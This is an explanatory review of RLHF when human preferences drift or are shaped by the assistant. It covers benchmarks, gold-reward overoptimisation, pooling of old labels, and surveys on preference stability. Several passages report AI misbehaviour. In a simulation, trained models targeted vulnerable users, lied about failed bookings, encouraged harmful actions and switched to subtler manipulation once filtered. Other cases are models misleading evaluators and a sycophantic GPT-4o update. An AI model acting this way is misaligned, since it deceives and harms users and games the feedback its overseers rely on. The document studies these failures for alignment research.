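| Booking a trip or table | No mention of errors in the booking tool, which always failed | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
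| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. When the researchers made only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and treated the others properly. It learned to target vulnerable users even faster in a variant where they weren't described as gullible and differed only in liking red instead of blue. In another variant, half the users were vulnerable and nothing in their opening messages revealed this. The model learned to partly tell them apart during the conversation, and behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

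Standard countermeasures did little to prevent harmful behaviour, which remained common when up to three quarters of the training data came from safety datasets. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model switched from lying to subtler ways of discouraging the user. Scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviours.

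The experiment is strong evidence that training on feedback can find and exploit a small group of users, but it doesn't show a model learning to change what people want. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this. They call the behaviour "feedback gaming" because the model exploited flaws in how users gave ratings, and they reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in preferences. The advice setting comes closest to changing preferences, since the model steered undecided users into a risky choice that improved their later ratings. But the researchers had arranged for that choice to turn out well, which they describe as unrealistic.

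They also found no sign of the long-horizon incentives that the theorem predicts. Training over conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and did not significantly increase harm compared with training over one or two steps. A better training method might give a different result.

Evidence from real people is more limited. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF taught models to mislead human evaluators about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct. Those models also exploited people's judgment without changing their preferences. Conversations in which Claude users seemed to have adopted false beliefs got more thumbs up than average, which suggests that some real feedback has the weakness the simulation assumed.

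### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too eager to please. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

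Before release, offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and it released the update. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

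This is good evidence that immediate approval can favour answers a developer later judges bad for users, but weak evidence about changing preferences. People who had always enjoyed agreement would have given the same ratings, and the update was live too briefly to reveal a slow change in taste. Some of the people who gave ratings may have grown used to agreeable answers from earlier versions of ChatGPT, but OpenAI's account includes no test of this.

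### Governing how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran argue that ParetoUD is too conservative, because assistants will influence people anyway and some of that influence is valuable. Their 2026 proposal, constructive alignment, would have an assistant pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five constraints on how it may change them:

- **Inner coherence:** It should not set people's short-term wants against their long-term goals and values.
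- **Reflective endorsement:** People should still approve of what happened when they look back on it.
- **Bounded influence:** Preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under a baseline policy.
- **Epistemic integrity:** Factual errors that shape people's preferences should not grow.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** When the assistant is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open.

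These constraints can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which the ratings alone could not. Bob would endorse his own conversion to conspiracy theories, so reflective endorsement would allow it, just as final reward does. Epistemic integrity would forbid it if the theories are false, but could allow a nudge to exercise, which need not mislead Diana. This constraint relies on a judgment about what is true, which comes from outside the person's preferences. It doesn't help with changes that involve no factual error, such as a growing taste for long answers or flattery.

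For those changes, the main safeguard is bounded influence, which Kanwal and Tran write as

Σ_t d(average θ_t with the assistant, average θ_t under the baseline) ≤ B

Here d is a measure of distance and B is the total change allowed. A second limit applies to the change at each step. Because the formula compares averages, it can miss influence that pushes people in opposite directions. If an assistant made half its users want much longer answers and the other half much shorter ones, the average might not change. Measuring the change in each person and then averaging would fix this, but it requires an estimate of how each person would have changed without the assistant.

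Kanwal and Tran's baseline is as hard to choose as Carroll and colleagues'. They suggest that it should depend on the setting, so an educational assistant might be compared with a human tutor. They accept that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline where people's current path involves addiction or violence. They leave open how to measure preferences, how large B should be and how to estimate well-being, and they have not tested the proposal on a working system.

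Even if a company measured its assistant's influence on users' preferences with a randomised experiment, it would still have to decide how much change to allow. A company that profits from people's attachment to its product has a reason to set that limit high.

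## Do fixed benchmarks and gold rewards hide preference change?

Researchers usually evaluate a reward model by counting how often it agrees with a stored set of labelled comparisons, or by comparing it with a gold reward, a fixed scoring model used in place of people. Neither changes when people's preferences change. A reward model can therefore keep its score while becoming a worse guide to what people want, or score lower because it followed a real change in preferences.

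### Accuracy on stored comparisons

The usual score is pairwise accuracy:

accuracy = share of stored comparisons in which r(x, chosen) > r(x, rejected)

RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, has 2,985 prompts with two answers each, according to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). The prompts cover chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning, and each comparison has one permanent label.

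Suppose a benchmark stores people's choices between the detailed and brief answers from the first period, when 80% chose detail. By the second period only 30% do. Two reward models, each trained on one period, would score as follows:

| Reward model | Accuracy on first-period labels | Accuracy on second-period labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first period, prefers detail | 80% | 30% |
| Trained on the second period, prefers brevity | 20% | 70% |

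A developer who has only the stored labels sees only the first column, and would reject the model that matches current preferences.

How much this matters depends on what the labels record. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, most of which have one right answer and three wrong ones. A program checks whether answers follow instructions such as avoiding the letter "u", and the researchers verified the maths answers by hand. They chose tests of correctness partly because human preferences are subjective. Correctness labels shouldn't go out of date, but a high score is little evidence that a model reflects current tastes in length or tone. The safety labels are more likely to go out of date, because views about what an assistant should refuse can change.

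Other benchmarks do store human preferences. *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026) describes five benchmarks for testing reward models, one of which includes 16,038 preference pairs meant to measure agreement with real people. That benchmark came out in October 2024, so its labels were almost two years old. They may still be a good guide, since relative preferences on Chatbot Arena were fairly stable for most of 2024, but the stored data can't confirm whether they are.

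Researchers have moved on from the original RewardBench for different reasons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) argues that the best models have almost no room left to improve on it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 didn't consistently improve results on other benchmarks. Newer tests are broader but still use stored answers. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) covers legal questions, and *RMGAP* (2026) covers people with diverse preferences. *RMGAP* also checks whether a model ranks answers the same way when someone rewords the prompt. A similar check across dates would require collecting new labels.

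A reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark is only a rough guide to how well it works in use, even when preferences don't change. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared benchmark rankings of reward models with rankings based on how well the models worked in use. Its own benchmark matched those rankings better than two alternatives did, but the rank correlation was only 0.26 when the reward models picked the best of several answers and 0.37 when they were used to train a policy.

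### The gold reward

A stored test can't show what happens when a policy trains hard against a reward model and starts writing unfamiliar answers. Measuring that with people would take a great many new labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. This gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, always choosing the answer it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90% of these labels, optimised answers against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model.

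The gold score first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. For reinforcement learning, the results fitted

gold score = d (α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. The fall is overoptimisation: the policy keeps raising its score on the learned reward model by exploiting that model's errors.

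Gao and colleagues also calculated that if k rounds of labelling each cover an equal part of the distance d, and α and β stay the same, the final gold score should rise by β d log k. A second round adds 0.69βd, while a fourth adds only 0.29βd.

The gold reward doesn't depend on time or on which policy is in use, so it satisfies the definition of stationary preferences exactly. New rounds can correct errors in the learned reward model but can never show that an old label is out of date. Gao and colleagues acknowledged a related limit, that their set-up doesn't capture any gap between the labels and what people intend.

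In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) still used a fixed gold model, with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence. The formula counts old and new comparisons equally, which is correct only if the gold reward never changes.

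### Four rounds with a fixed gold reward

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used this method to study repeated RLHF. They ran four rounds using AlpacaFarm, a public collection of instructions. In each round:

1. The current policy, a language model with 410 million parameters, wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. A fixed gold model with 7 billion parameters chose between them.
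3. The researchers trained a new reward model, with 70 million or 160 million parameters, on the labels.
4. They trained a policy against it and measured the gold score on 2,000 other instructions.

They compared keeping only the latest round of labels, pooling every round, and sampling equally from all rounds so that the dataset stayed the same size. Pooling worked best, and sampling did slightly better than using only the latest labels. In the first round, the gold score had collapsed, turning negative once the policy moved far enough from its starting point. All three methods greatly reduced this collapse.

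Gains faded after three rounds for most methods, and some overoptimisation remained after four. Starting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. Policies carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation. Averaging the reward models from different rounds worked less well than pooling the labels, although some ways of combining the larger reward models came close.

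This is good evidence for pooling when old labels are still correct and data are scarce. Pooling increased the training set from 1,000 comparisons to 4,000. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models learned very little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so the extra data may have been especially valuable.

Wolf and colleagues point out that repeated RLHF is performative prediction, because each reward model changes the answers in the next dataset. In their experiment, though, the gold model would label any given pair of answers the same way in every round, so the loop produces covariate shift but no label drift.

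### Would pooling still win if preferences changed?

When Son and colleagues simulated drift, giving old labels less weight worked better than weighting all labels equally. This doesn't contradict Wolf and colleagues' result, because Wolf and colleagues kept the gold reward fixed, and Son and colleagues trained on a dataset collected in advance, so their policy never generated the next batch of training data.

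A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose there are four rounds with n labels each for one kind of comparison, and the share choosing detail changes by δ after the second round. Pooling gets the current share wrong by δ/2 on average but has four times as much data as the latest round alone. If the share p is roughly the same size throughout, pooling has the smaller expected squared error when

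δ² < 3p(1 − p) / n

When p is near 50%, pooling is better only if the change is less than about 2.7 percentage points with 1,000 relevant labels per round, or about 27 points with 10. Pooling therefore suits rare kinds of question better than it suits a quality such as length, which affects almost every comparison.

Discarding data from a large dataset may also do little harm. If Aouad and colleagues' formula holds and data are the limiting factor, discarding three quarters of 300,000 comparisons would reduce the achievable gain by only about 6%.

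A direct test could repeat Wolf and colleagues' experiment with a gold reward that changes:

G_k(x, a) = G(x, a) + s_k f(a) − c (m_k − m_0) f(a)

G is the original gold reward, and f(a) is the length of answer a. The number s_k changes on a schedule that the researchers set. m_k is the average length of the answers people have been receiving before round k, and m_0 is the average for the original policy. The constant c controls how people respond to the policy.

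| Gold reward | Setting | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | s_k = 0, c = 0 | Stationary preferences |
| Scheduled | s_k falls after round 2, c = 0 | Drift towards shorter answers |
| Responsive | s_k = 0, c > 0 | People tire of long answers |
| Responsive | s_k = 0, c < 0 | People come to like the length they get |

Under each gold reward, the researchers would compare pooling, using only the latest labels, discounting by age, and selective forgetting. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) offers a model for selective forgetting. Its system chooses which of several language models' answers to show a user. If a rating is surprisingly far from the system's prediction, it becomes less certain about answers with similar features and explores them again, while keeping what it has learned about everything else. In simulations where only some preferences changed, the system scored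 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget everything at the same rate. An RLHF version could discount each quality of an answer separately, which NS-DPO does not do.

Pooling should do best under the fixed gold reward, and methods that favour recent labels should do best after a large scheduled change. Results are harder to predict when preferences respond to the policy, though pooling may help by dampening the swings between long and short answers described earlier. The researchers should score each policy with both the original gold reward and the reward that applies after people have responded to that policy. If people come to like whatever length they get, a policy could score well on the later reward and badly on the original.

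The experiment would be feasible, at about 6,800 GPU-hours. Wolf and colleagues needed about 35 hours on one GPU for each four-round run, plus 18 hours for scoring. Testing four gold rewards with four ways of using the labels, repeated eight times, would take 128 runs. The results would show which way of using the labels suits each kind of preference change, but not which kinds occur in real data.

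### Live leaderboards

Chatbot Arena collects new prompts and votes every day, so its benchmark isn't fixed. But it has usually combined votes from different dates into one Bradley-Terry score per model, and it stops testing most older models.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, simulated how retiring a model can change a leaderboard's rankings when the mix of tasks shifts. Four models, A to D, competed on two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% of the time on the second. Most of the first 1,000 votes came from the first kind, and most of the next 1,000 came from the second. Compared with a leaderboard that kept all four models throughout, one that retired D halfway ranked A and D lower and B and C higher.

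D fell because it was never compared on the task that suited it. With only one task in each phase, B would have won 55% of its comparisons with D if the two had been compared equally often in both phases, a score difference of 0.20. If D had been retired after the first phase, B would have won 90%, a difference of 2.20.

Singh and colleagues treat the ranking without retirements as the true one, but it also mixes results from different phases. D beats B 80% of the time in the second phase, yet B still ranks slightly ahead when the phases are combined. The simulation changes the tasks but not each model's chance of winning on a given task, so it is an example of covariate shift. The same arithmetic would apply if voters' tastes changed, and a model retired while people liked detail would keep the score it earned then.

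Both conditions occurred on the real site. Languages other than English rose from 23.9% of prompts in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and Singh and colleagues count 205 of 243 public models as retired without notice. In a second simulation, they restricted which pairs of seven models could be compared. The scores recovered the true order when there were enough links between models, but four models were ranked wrongly when there were too few. Keeping some older models in regular competition would help connect early and late votes.

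A leaderboard can also give each model a separate score for each period. Bakshi and colleagues fitted weekly scores to the Arena votes to check their own results. Such scores can show changes in relative preferences, but not a general rise in standards.

New votes don't guarantee a fresh test either. In Singh and colleagues' sample, 7.3% of prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. When they raised the share of Arena data in a small model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a test built from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. A model can therefore rank higher on the leaderboard by learning what Arena voters ask and like.

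### Comparing models on a moving target

Defenders of fixed benchmarks can reply that changing the labels makes scores impossible to compare. Suppose last year's reward model agreed with 75% of last year's labels, and this year's model agrees with 74% of this year's labels. The new model might be worse, or the new labels might be harder to predict.

The developer can find out by running the old model on the new labels. If it scores 71%, the new model is three points better at predicting current preferences, and the change in labels lowered the old model's score by four points. A fair comparison requires testing both models on the same labels, but those labels can be new. Permanent labels are necessary for comparisons with published scores when nobody can run the old model any more, and they are the right choice for questions whose correct answer doesn't change.

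A developer can check whether the labels themselves have changed by having people relabel a fixed core of prompts and answers in every round. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest using repeated ratings to find benchmark items that people judge inconsistently. The core's answers will gradually become less like those of current models, so each round should also add new comparisons and keep them for at least one more round. Measuring the assistant's own influence would still require a randomised experiment.

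Some benchmarks regularly replace their questions. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) lists LiveBench and LiveCodeBench among tests designed to resist contamination, where a model has already seen the questions in training. But new questions don't reveal preference change if the standard for a good answer stays the same.

Dated test sets are more useful for this purpose. The developer stores the date of every label and reports a separate score for each period. Keswani and colleagues did something similar when they tested models trained on one session against people's answers in later sessions. A high score on last year's labels and a low score on this year's suggest that the model is out of date, unless the newer comparisons are harder.

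*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an assistant can track user preferences that change at known times. It contains 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations. Some users' preferences change after a life event, such as a new job, which they mention without stating the new preference. The assistant must choose the reply that suits the user now. When a preference has changed, one of the four wrong replies usually fits the old preference, so the test can distinguish an outdated answer from other mistakes.

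All 25 models in the main test did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by 2.7 percentage points on average. They chose the outdated reply in 29.2% of their errors, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. These differences are small, but a further test on 200 questions gives stronger evidence that models miss the change. Adding one sentence stating the change raised the accuracy of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, by 22 and 11 points.

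Li and colleagues simulated the users but set the rate of preference change using surveys of 160 people over 13 weeks. People had linked six preferences to each planned event. After 17.5% of the planned events that took place, two to five of those six preferences moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that movement may come from people using the scale inconsistently. The surveys covered everyday matters such as food and work habits, so they can't show how quickly preferences about an assistant's answers change. Researchers could use similar surveys about those answers to set a realistic schedule for a changing gold reward.

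## When is it harmless to assume fixed preferences?

A developer who knows that preferences change can still be right to assume they are fixed. A model with a changing reward has to estimate both the reward and its change from the same labels, and if the change is small, estimating it can add more error than it removes. The simplest way to allow for change is to discard old labels, which makes the estimate less precise. A developer can calculate how large the change would have to be to justify that loss of precision.

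### How much change is too much?

Suppose a developer wants to estimate what share of people choose answer A today. The developer has n new labels and m old ones for this kind of comparison, and the share has shifted by D between the two batches. Each label has variance v = p(1 − p), where p is the share choosing A, so v is 0.24 if 60% choose A.

With only the new labels, the mean squared error is v/n. Pooling lowers the random part of the error to v/(n + m), but the old labels also pull the estimate away from the current share by mD/(n + m). Pooling is therefore better if

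v/(n + m) + (mD/(n + m))² < v/n

which simplifies to

D² < v(1/n + 1/m)

| New labels | Old labels | Largest shift at which pooling helps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 6.9 points |
| 100 | 10,000 | 4.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.6 points |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.7 points |

The right-hand side of the rule is also the variance of the difference between the two observed shares. Pooling therefore helps when the true shift is smaller than one standard error of that difference. A standard test would detect a shift of one standard error only about 17% of the time.

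A test that finds no shift isn't enough to justify pooling old and new labels. If the two batches are the same size, a shift of twice the limit makes the pooled estimate's squared error 2.5 times that of an estimate from the new labels alone, and the test would miss such a shift almost half the time.

Old labels can also be given less weight instead of being discarded. At the limit, with equal batches, giving each old label a third of a new label's weight cuts the squared error by a quarter compared with either pooling fully or discarding. But the best weight depends on D. Discounting may do little harm when labels are plentiful, since Son and colleagues found that their method matched ordinary DPO when there was no drift.

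The rule is stricter than some uses require, because it concerns the share of people who choose an answer, and some uses only need to know which answer most people choose. If 90% of people used to choose A and 70% do now, pooling equal numbers of old and new choices gives 80%. That is a poor estimate of the current share, but it still ranks A first.

### Weak and even influence

The pooling rule doesn't cover changes that the assistant causes. In Hardt's retraining equation, the learned reward settles at taste / (1 − b), where b is the strength of the model's influence. If b is between −1 and 1 and the same for every answer, the learned reward rescales people's independent tastes but keeps their order.

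Real influence is unlikely to be exactly even, and the order can survive less unevenness as influence gets stronger. In the earlier example, people independently value a frank answer at 1.0 and a flattering one at 0.8. The frank answer stays ahead if

1.0 / (1 − b_frank) > 0.8 / (1 − b_flattering)

If the assistant has no influence on the taste for frankness (b = 0), b for flattery can be as high as 0.2 without reversing the ranking. If b for frankness is 0.8, b for flattery can't exceed 0.84. The gap needed to reverse the ranking shrinks from 0.2 to 0.04, so assuming fixed preferences is harmless only if influence is weak as well as roughly even.

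Even when influence doesn't change which answer people prefer, it can change the scale of the rewards. This can affect a policy trained with a KL penalty, because the policy depends on the reward divided by β. The effect is largest at intermediate values of β. Suppose 60% of people would choose the detailed answer without influence, the reference model gives the detailed and brief answers equally often, and influence doubles the reward difference between them. With β = 1, the share of detailed answers under the best policy rises from 60% to 69%. With β = 0.1, it rises from 98% to almost 100%, and with β = 10, from 51% to 52%.

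The scale of the rewards doesn't matter if the developer adjusts β to reach a chosen KL divergence from the reference model, because doubling every reward then doubles the β required and leaves the policy unchanged. But when the developer adds rewards from different sources, rescaling only one of them can reverse a decision. If an answer gains 1.0 for helpfulness and loses 1.5 for safety, its total is −0.5. If influence on people's preferences doubles only the helpfulness reward, the total becomes +0.5.

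Pooling batches of labels is also riskier when the deployed model influences labellers. Suppose the first batch came from an unusual group. In later batches, half the labellers follow their own taste and half choose each answer as often as the deployed model predicts. A developer who trains only on the newest batch halves the remaining error each round, so the error falls below a tenth of its original size after four rounds. A developer who trains on every batch, all of the same size, needs more than 120 rounds. Hardt derives the formula for language models trained partly on their own text, but the arithmetic is the same for shares of labels.

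### How stable are preferences over weeks and years?

Assuming fixed preferences is probably safer for a reward model trained on many people's labels than for an assistant that learns one person's preferences. The reward model relies on the average choice staying stable, and research on attitudes to risk and delay suggests that averages change less than individuals do.

Over two years, Meier and Sprenger, in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, used real payments to measure how about 1,400 people traded sooner money against later money. The overall pattern of choices didn't change, though some individuals' choices did. Drichoutis and Vassilopoulos (2016), in *Intertemporal stability of survey-based measures of risk and time preferences*, found that averages on six survey measures were very stable between 2013 and 2015, while individuals' responses varied on at least some of them. A laboratory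 experiment, *Temporal stability of risk preference measures*, also found stable averages but variation within individuals.

Average preferences can still change over time. Drichoutis and Vassilopoulos describe one study in which 130 students were more impatient on average when asked again later, and another in which children made fewer impulsive choices at 14 than at 12.

How people express a preference affects how stable it looks. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu et al., 2025) combined data on risk preferences from 579,114 people. Estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error, averaged 0.61 when people described their own willingness to take risks but only 0.25 when they chose between options such as lotteries. Correlations between earlier and later answers also fell as more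 years passed between them, especially for self-descriptions.

A single choice in preference data may be weak evidence of what the person prefers, but random errors largely cancel in an average over many people. However, correlations between measurements of the same people at different times show only whether they keep their positions relative to one another. If everyone's liking for risk grew by the same amount, the correlation could be perfect even though the average had changed.

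Moral judgments show a similar mix of wavering and stability. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five in six dilemmas, then asked again about a week later. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.66, and on average 14% of people switched sides on a given dilemma. When 241 of them answered a third time, those who had changed a rating were more likely to change it again. Most of the changes therefore seem to have been temporary, and only 16% of people said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind. The 14% switching rate is similar to the 6–20% rate at which Keswani and colleagues found that people departed from their usual answers about kidney allocation.

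Lasting changes in preferences are usually small over several years. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, studied 183 questions that a US survey asked the same people three times over four years. If people change their minds for good, their answers should be more alike two years apart than four years apart, whereas if they waver around a settled view, the gap shouldn't matter. Across 536 cases, each consisting of one question in one of three groups of respondents, 71% fitted settled views better, 16% fitted lasting change better, and the rest were unclear. A stricter model, in which the average answer also stayed constant, fitted 83% of cases acceptably, though such a fit can't rule out shifts of a few points.

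Researchers find lasting change more often in longer surveys. In *Change in personal culture over the life course*, Lersch (2023) used long-running panels to argue that people keep changing as adults. In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues largely reconciled the two results by asking how much people change instead of whether they do. Across 609 questions in five countries, they found that change was common but generally small. They estimated that people in Lersch's data changed by an average of about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years.

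If everyone's preferences changed by that much in the same direction, a 60–40 split would shift by roughly three percentage points in a decade, or 0.3 points a year. By the pooling rule, combining labels from two successive years would then help unless the developer had more than about 50,000 labels a year for the same kind of comparison.

That supports assuming fixed preferences for many broad attitudes, but not all. *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) found more lasting change among young adults and on prominent issues such as gay marriage. None of these studies asked people to compare an assistant's answers, and a preference for one phrasing over another may be much less settled than a view on civil liberties.

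### Which tasks meet the conditions?

| Task | Drift from outside causes | Influence from the assistant | Is a fixed reward safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that can be checked | Little, unless the facts change | Can mislead labellers, but not a sound check | Usually |
| Contested moral or political questions | Slow on most issues, faster on prominent ones | Possible, and often hard to notice | Often for averages over a few years, less so for individuals |
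| Style and tone | Largely unmeasured | Constant exposure, probably uneven | Only after testing |
| Advice over months | Likely as a person's life changes | Repeated, and aimed at the person giving feedback | Rarely |

The table's ranking of tasks is a judgment, since no study has compared all four directly. Tasks with checkable answers come first because correctness doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Old labels for a sum or a working computer program stay correct, although labels for a tax rate or a company policy may not.

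For political questions, the surveys make it reasonable to start by assuming that opinions change slowly. A developer should still examine prominent issues separately, because an average over hundreds of topics could hide a rapid change in one. It also shouldn't assume that people whose opinions are stable will keep judging answers the same way. Their views on immigration might stay the same while they come to expect a more balanced reply about it.

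The assumption is harder to judge for style. Relative judgments on Chatbot Arena were steady for most of 2024, but they averaged over many qualities. Almost every comparison carries some information about length or tone, so the developer may have tens of thousands of labels for these qualities. With that many labels, the pooling rule allows only a tiny shift in preferences. Discarding the old labels loses little precision, though, because 10,000 new ones already give a standard error of about half a percentage point.

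When an assistant advises someone over months, one of the two conditions can be met while the other is not. With ten old and ten new labels from one person, the rule would allow pooling for a shift of up to 22 points. But the assistant may have caused that shift, and the person's choices will train the next version. Pooling could give the best estimate of what someone now chooses about their career, for example, without showing whether they would have wanted it on their own.

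### Does frequent retraining make the question moot?

Retraining every month largely prevents outside drift from making estimates seriously outdated. Hardt's equation also allows people's independent tastes to change between rounds. If the strength of influence always stays below some limit less than 1, the first model's effect gradually fades with retraining, even if tastes never settle.

Even after the first model's influence fades, later models continue to influence people's preferences. If people's independent taste for an answer rises steadily, the equation implies that the learned reward lags its moving stable point by 1 / (1 − b) rounds. With b = 0.5, the lag is two rounds, so retraining monthly instead of quarterly cuts it from six months to two. The stable point is still twice the independent taste on either schedule.

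Shorter rounds might weaken each model's influence on people's tastes by giving it less time to change them. But if successive models are similar, each one adds to the change made by the last, and people's tastes can end up the same as they would with longer rounds.

Frequent retraining also leaves fewer labels per round. A developer that collects 12,000 labels a year has 3,000 for each quarterly round but only 1,000 for each monthly one. If it adds old labels to regain precision, it brings back some of the delay it was trying to avoid.

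### Checks before assuming fixed preferences

A team can't easily use repeated comparisons to prove that a shift is below the pooling limit, because that would take almost four times as many comparisons per batch as there are training labels. It is more practical to test whether the old labels help and to rule out shifts large enough to matter.

1. **Test the old labels on new choices.** Set aside some of the newest labels at random. Train one reward model on all the remaining labels and another on only the recent ones, then compare their predictions on the labels set aside. If the model with old labels does at least as well, drift is probably not a reason to discard them.
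2. **Look at important qualities separately.** Repeat the comparison for length, flattery, prominent political issues and anything else that might change faster than the average.
3. **Repeat a fixed set of comparisons.** About 740 in each batch give a margin of error of five percentage points either way. OpenAI's summarisation team ran a looser version of this check.
4. **Try a different reward scale.** Double the learned rewards without changing β or any other reward, and see whether the policy changes in ways that matter. If it does, even influence that preserves the ranking isn't harmless.
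5. **Measure the assistant's influence.** If labellers use the assistant, run a randomised experiment with different versions of it. Compare the effect across kinds of answer, since a small average could hide a large effect on flattery. Good predictions of new choices can't replace this experiment, because a settled feedback loop produces them too.
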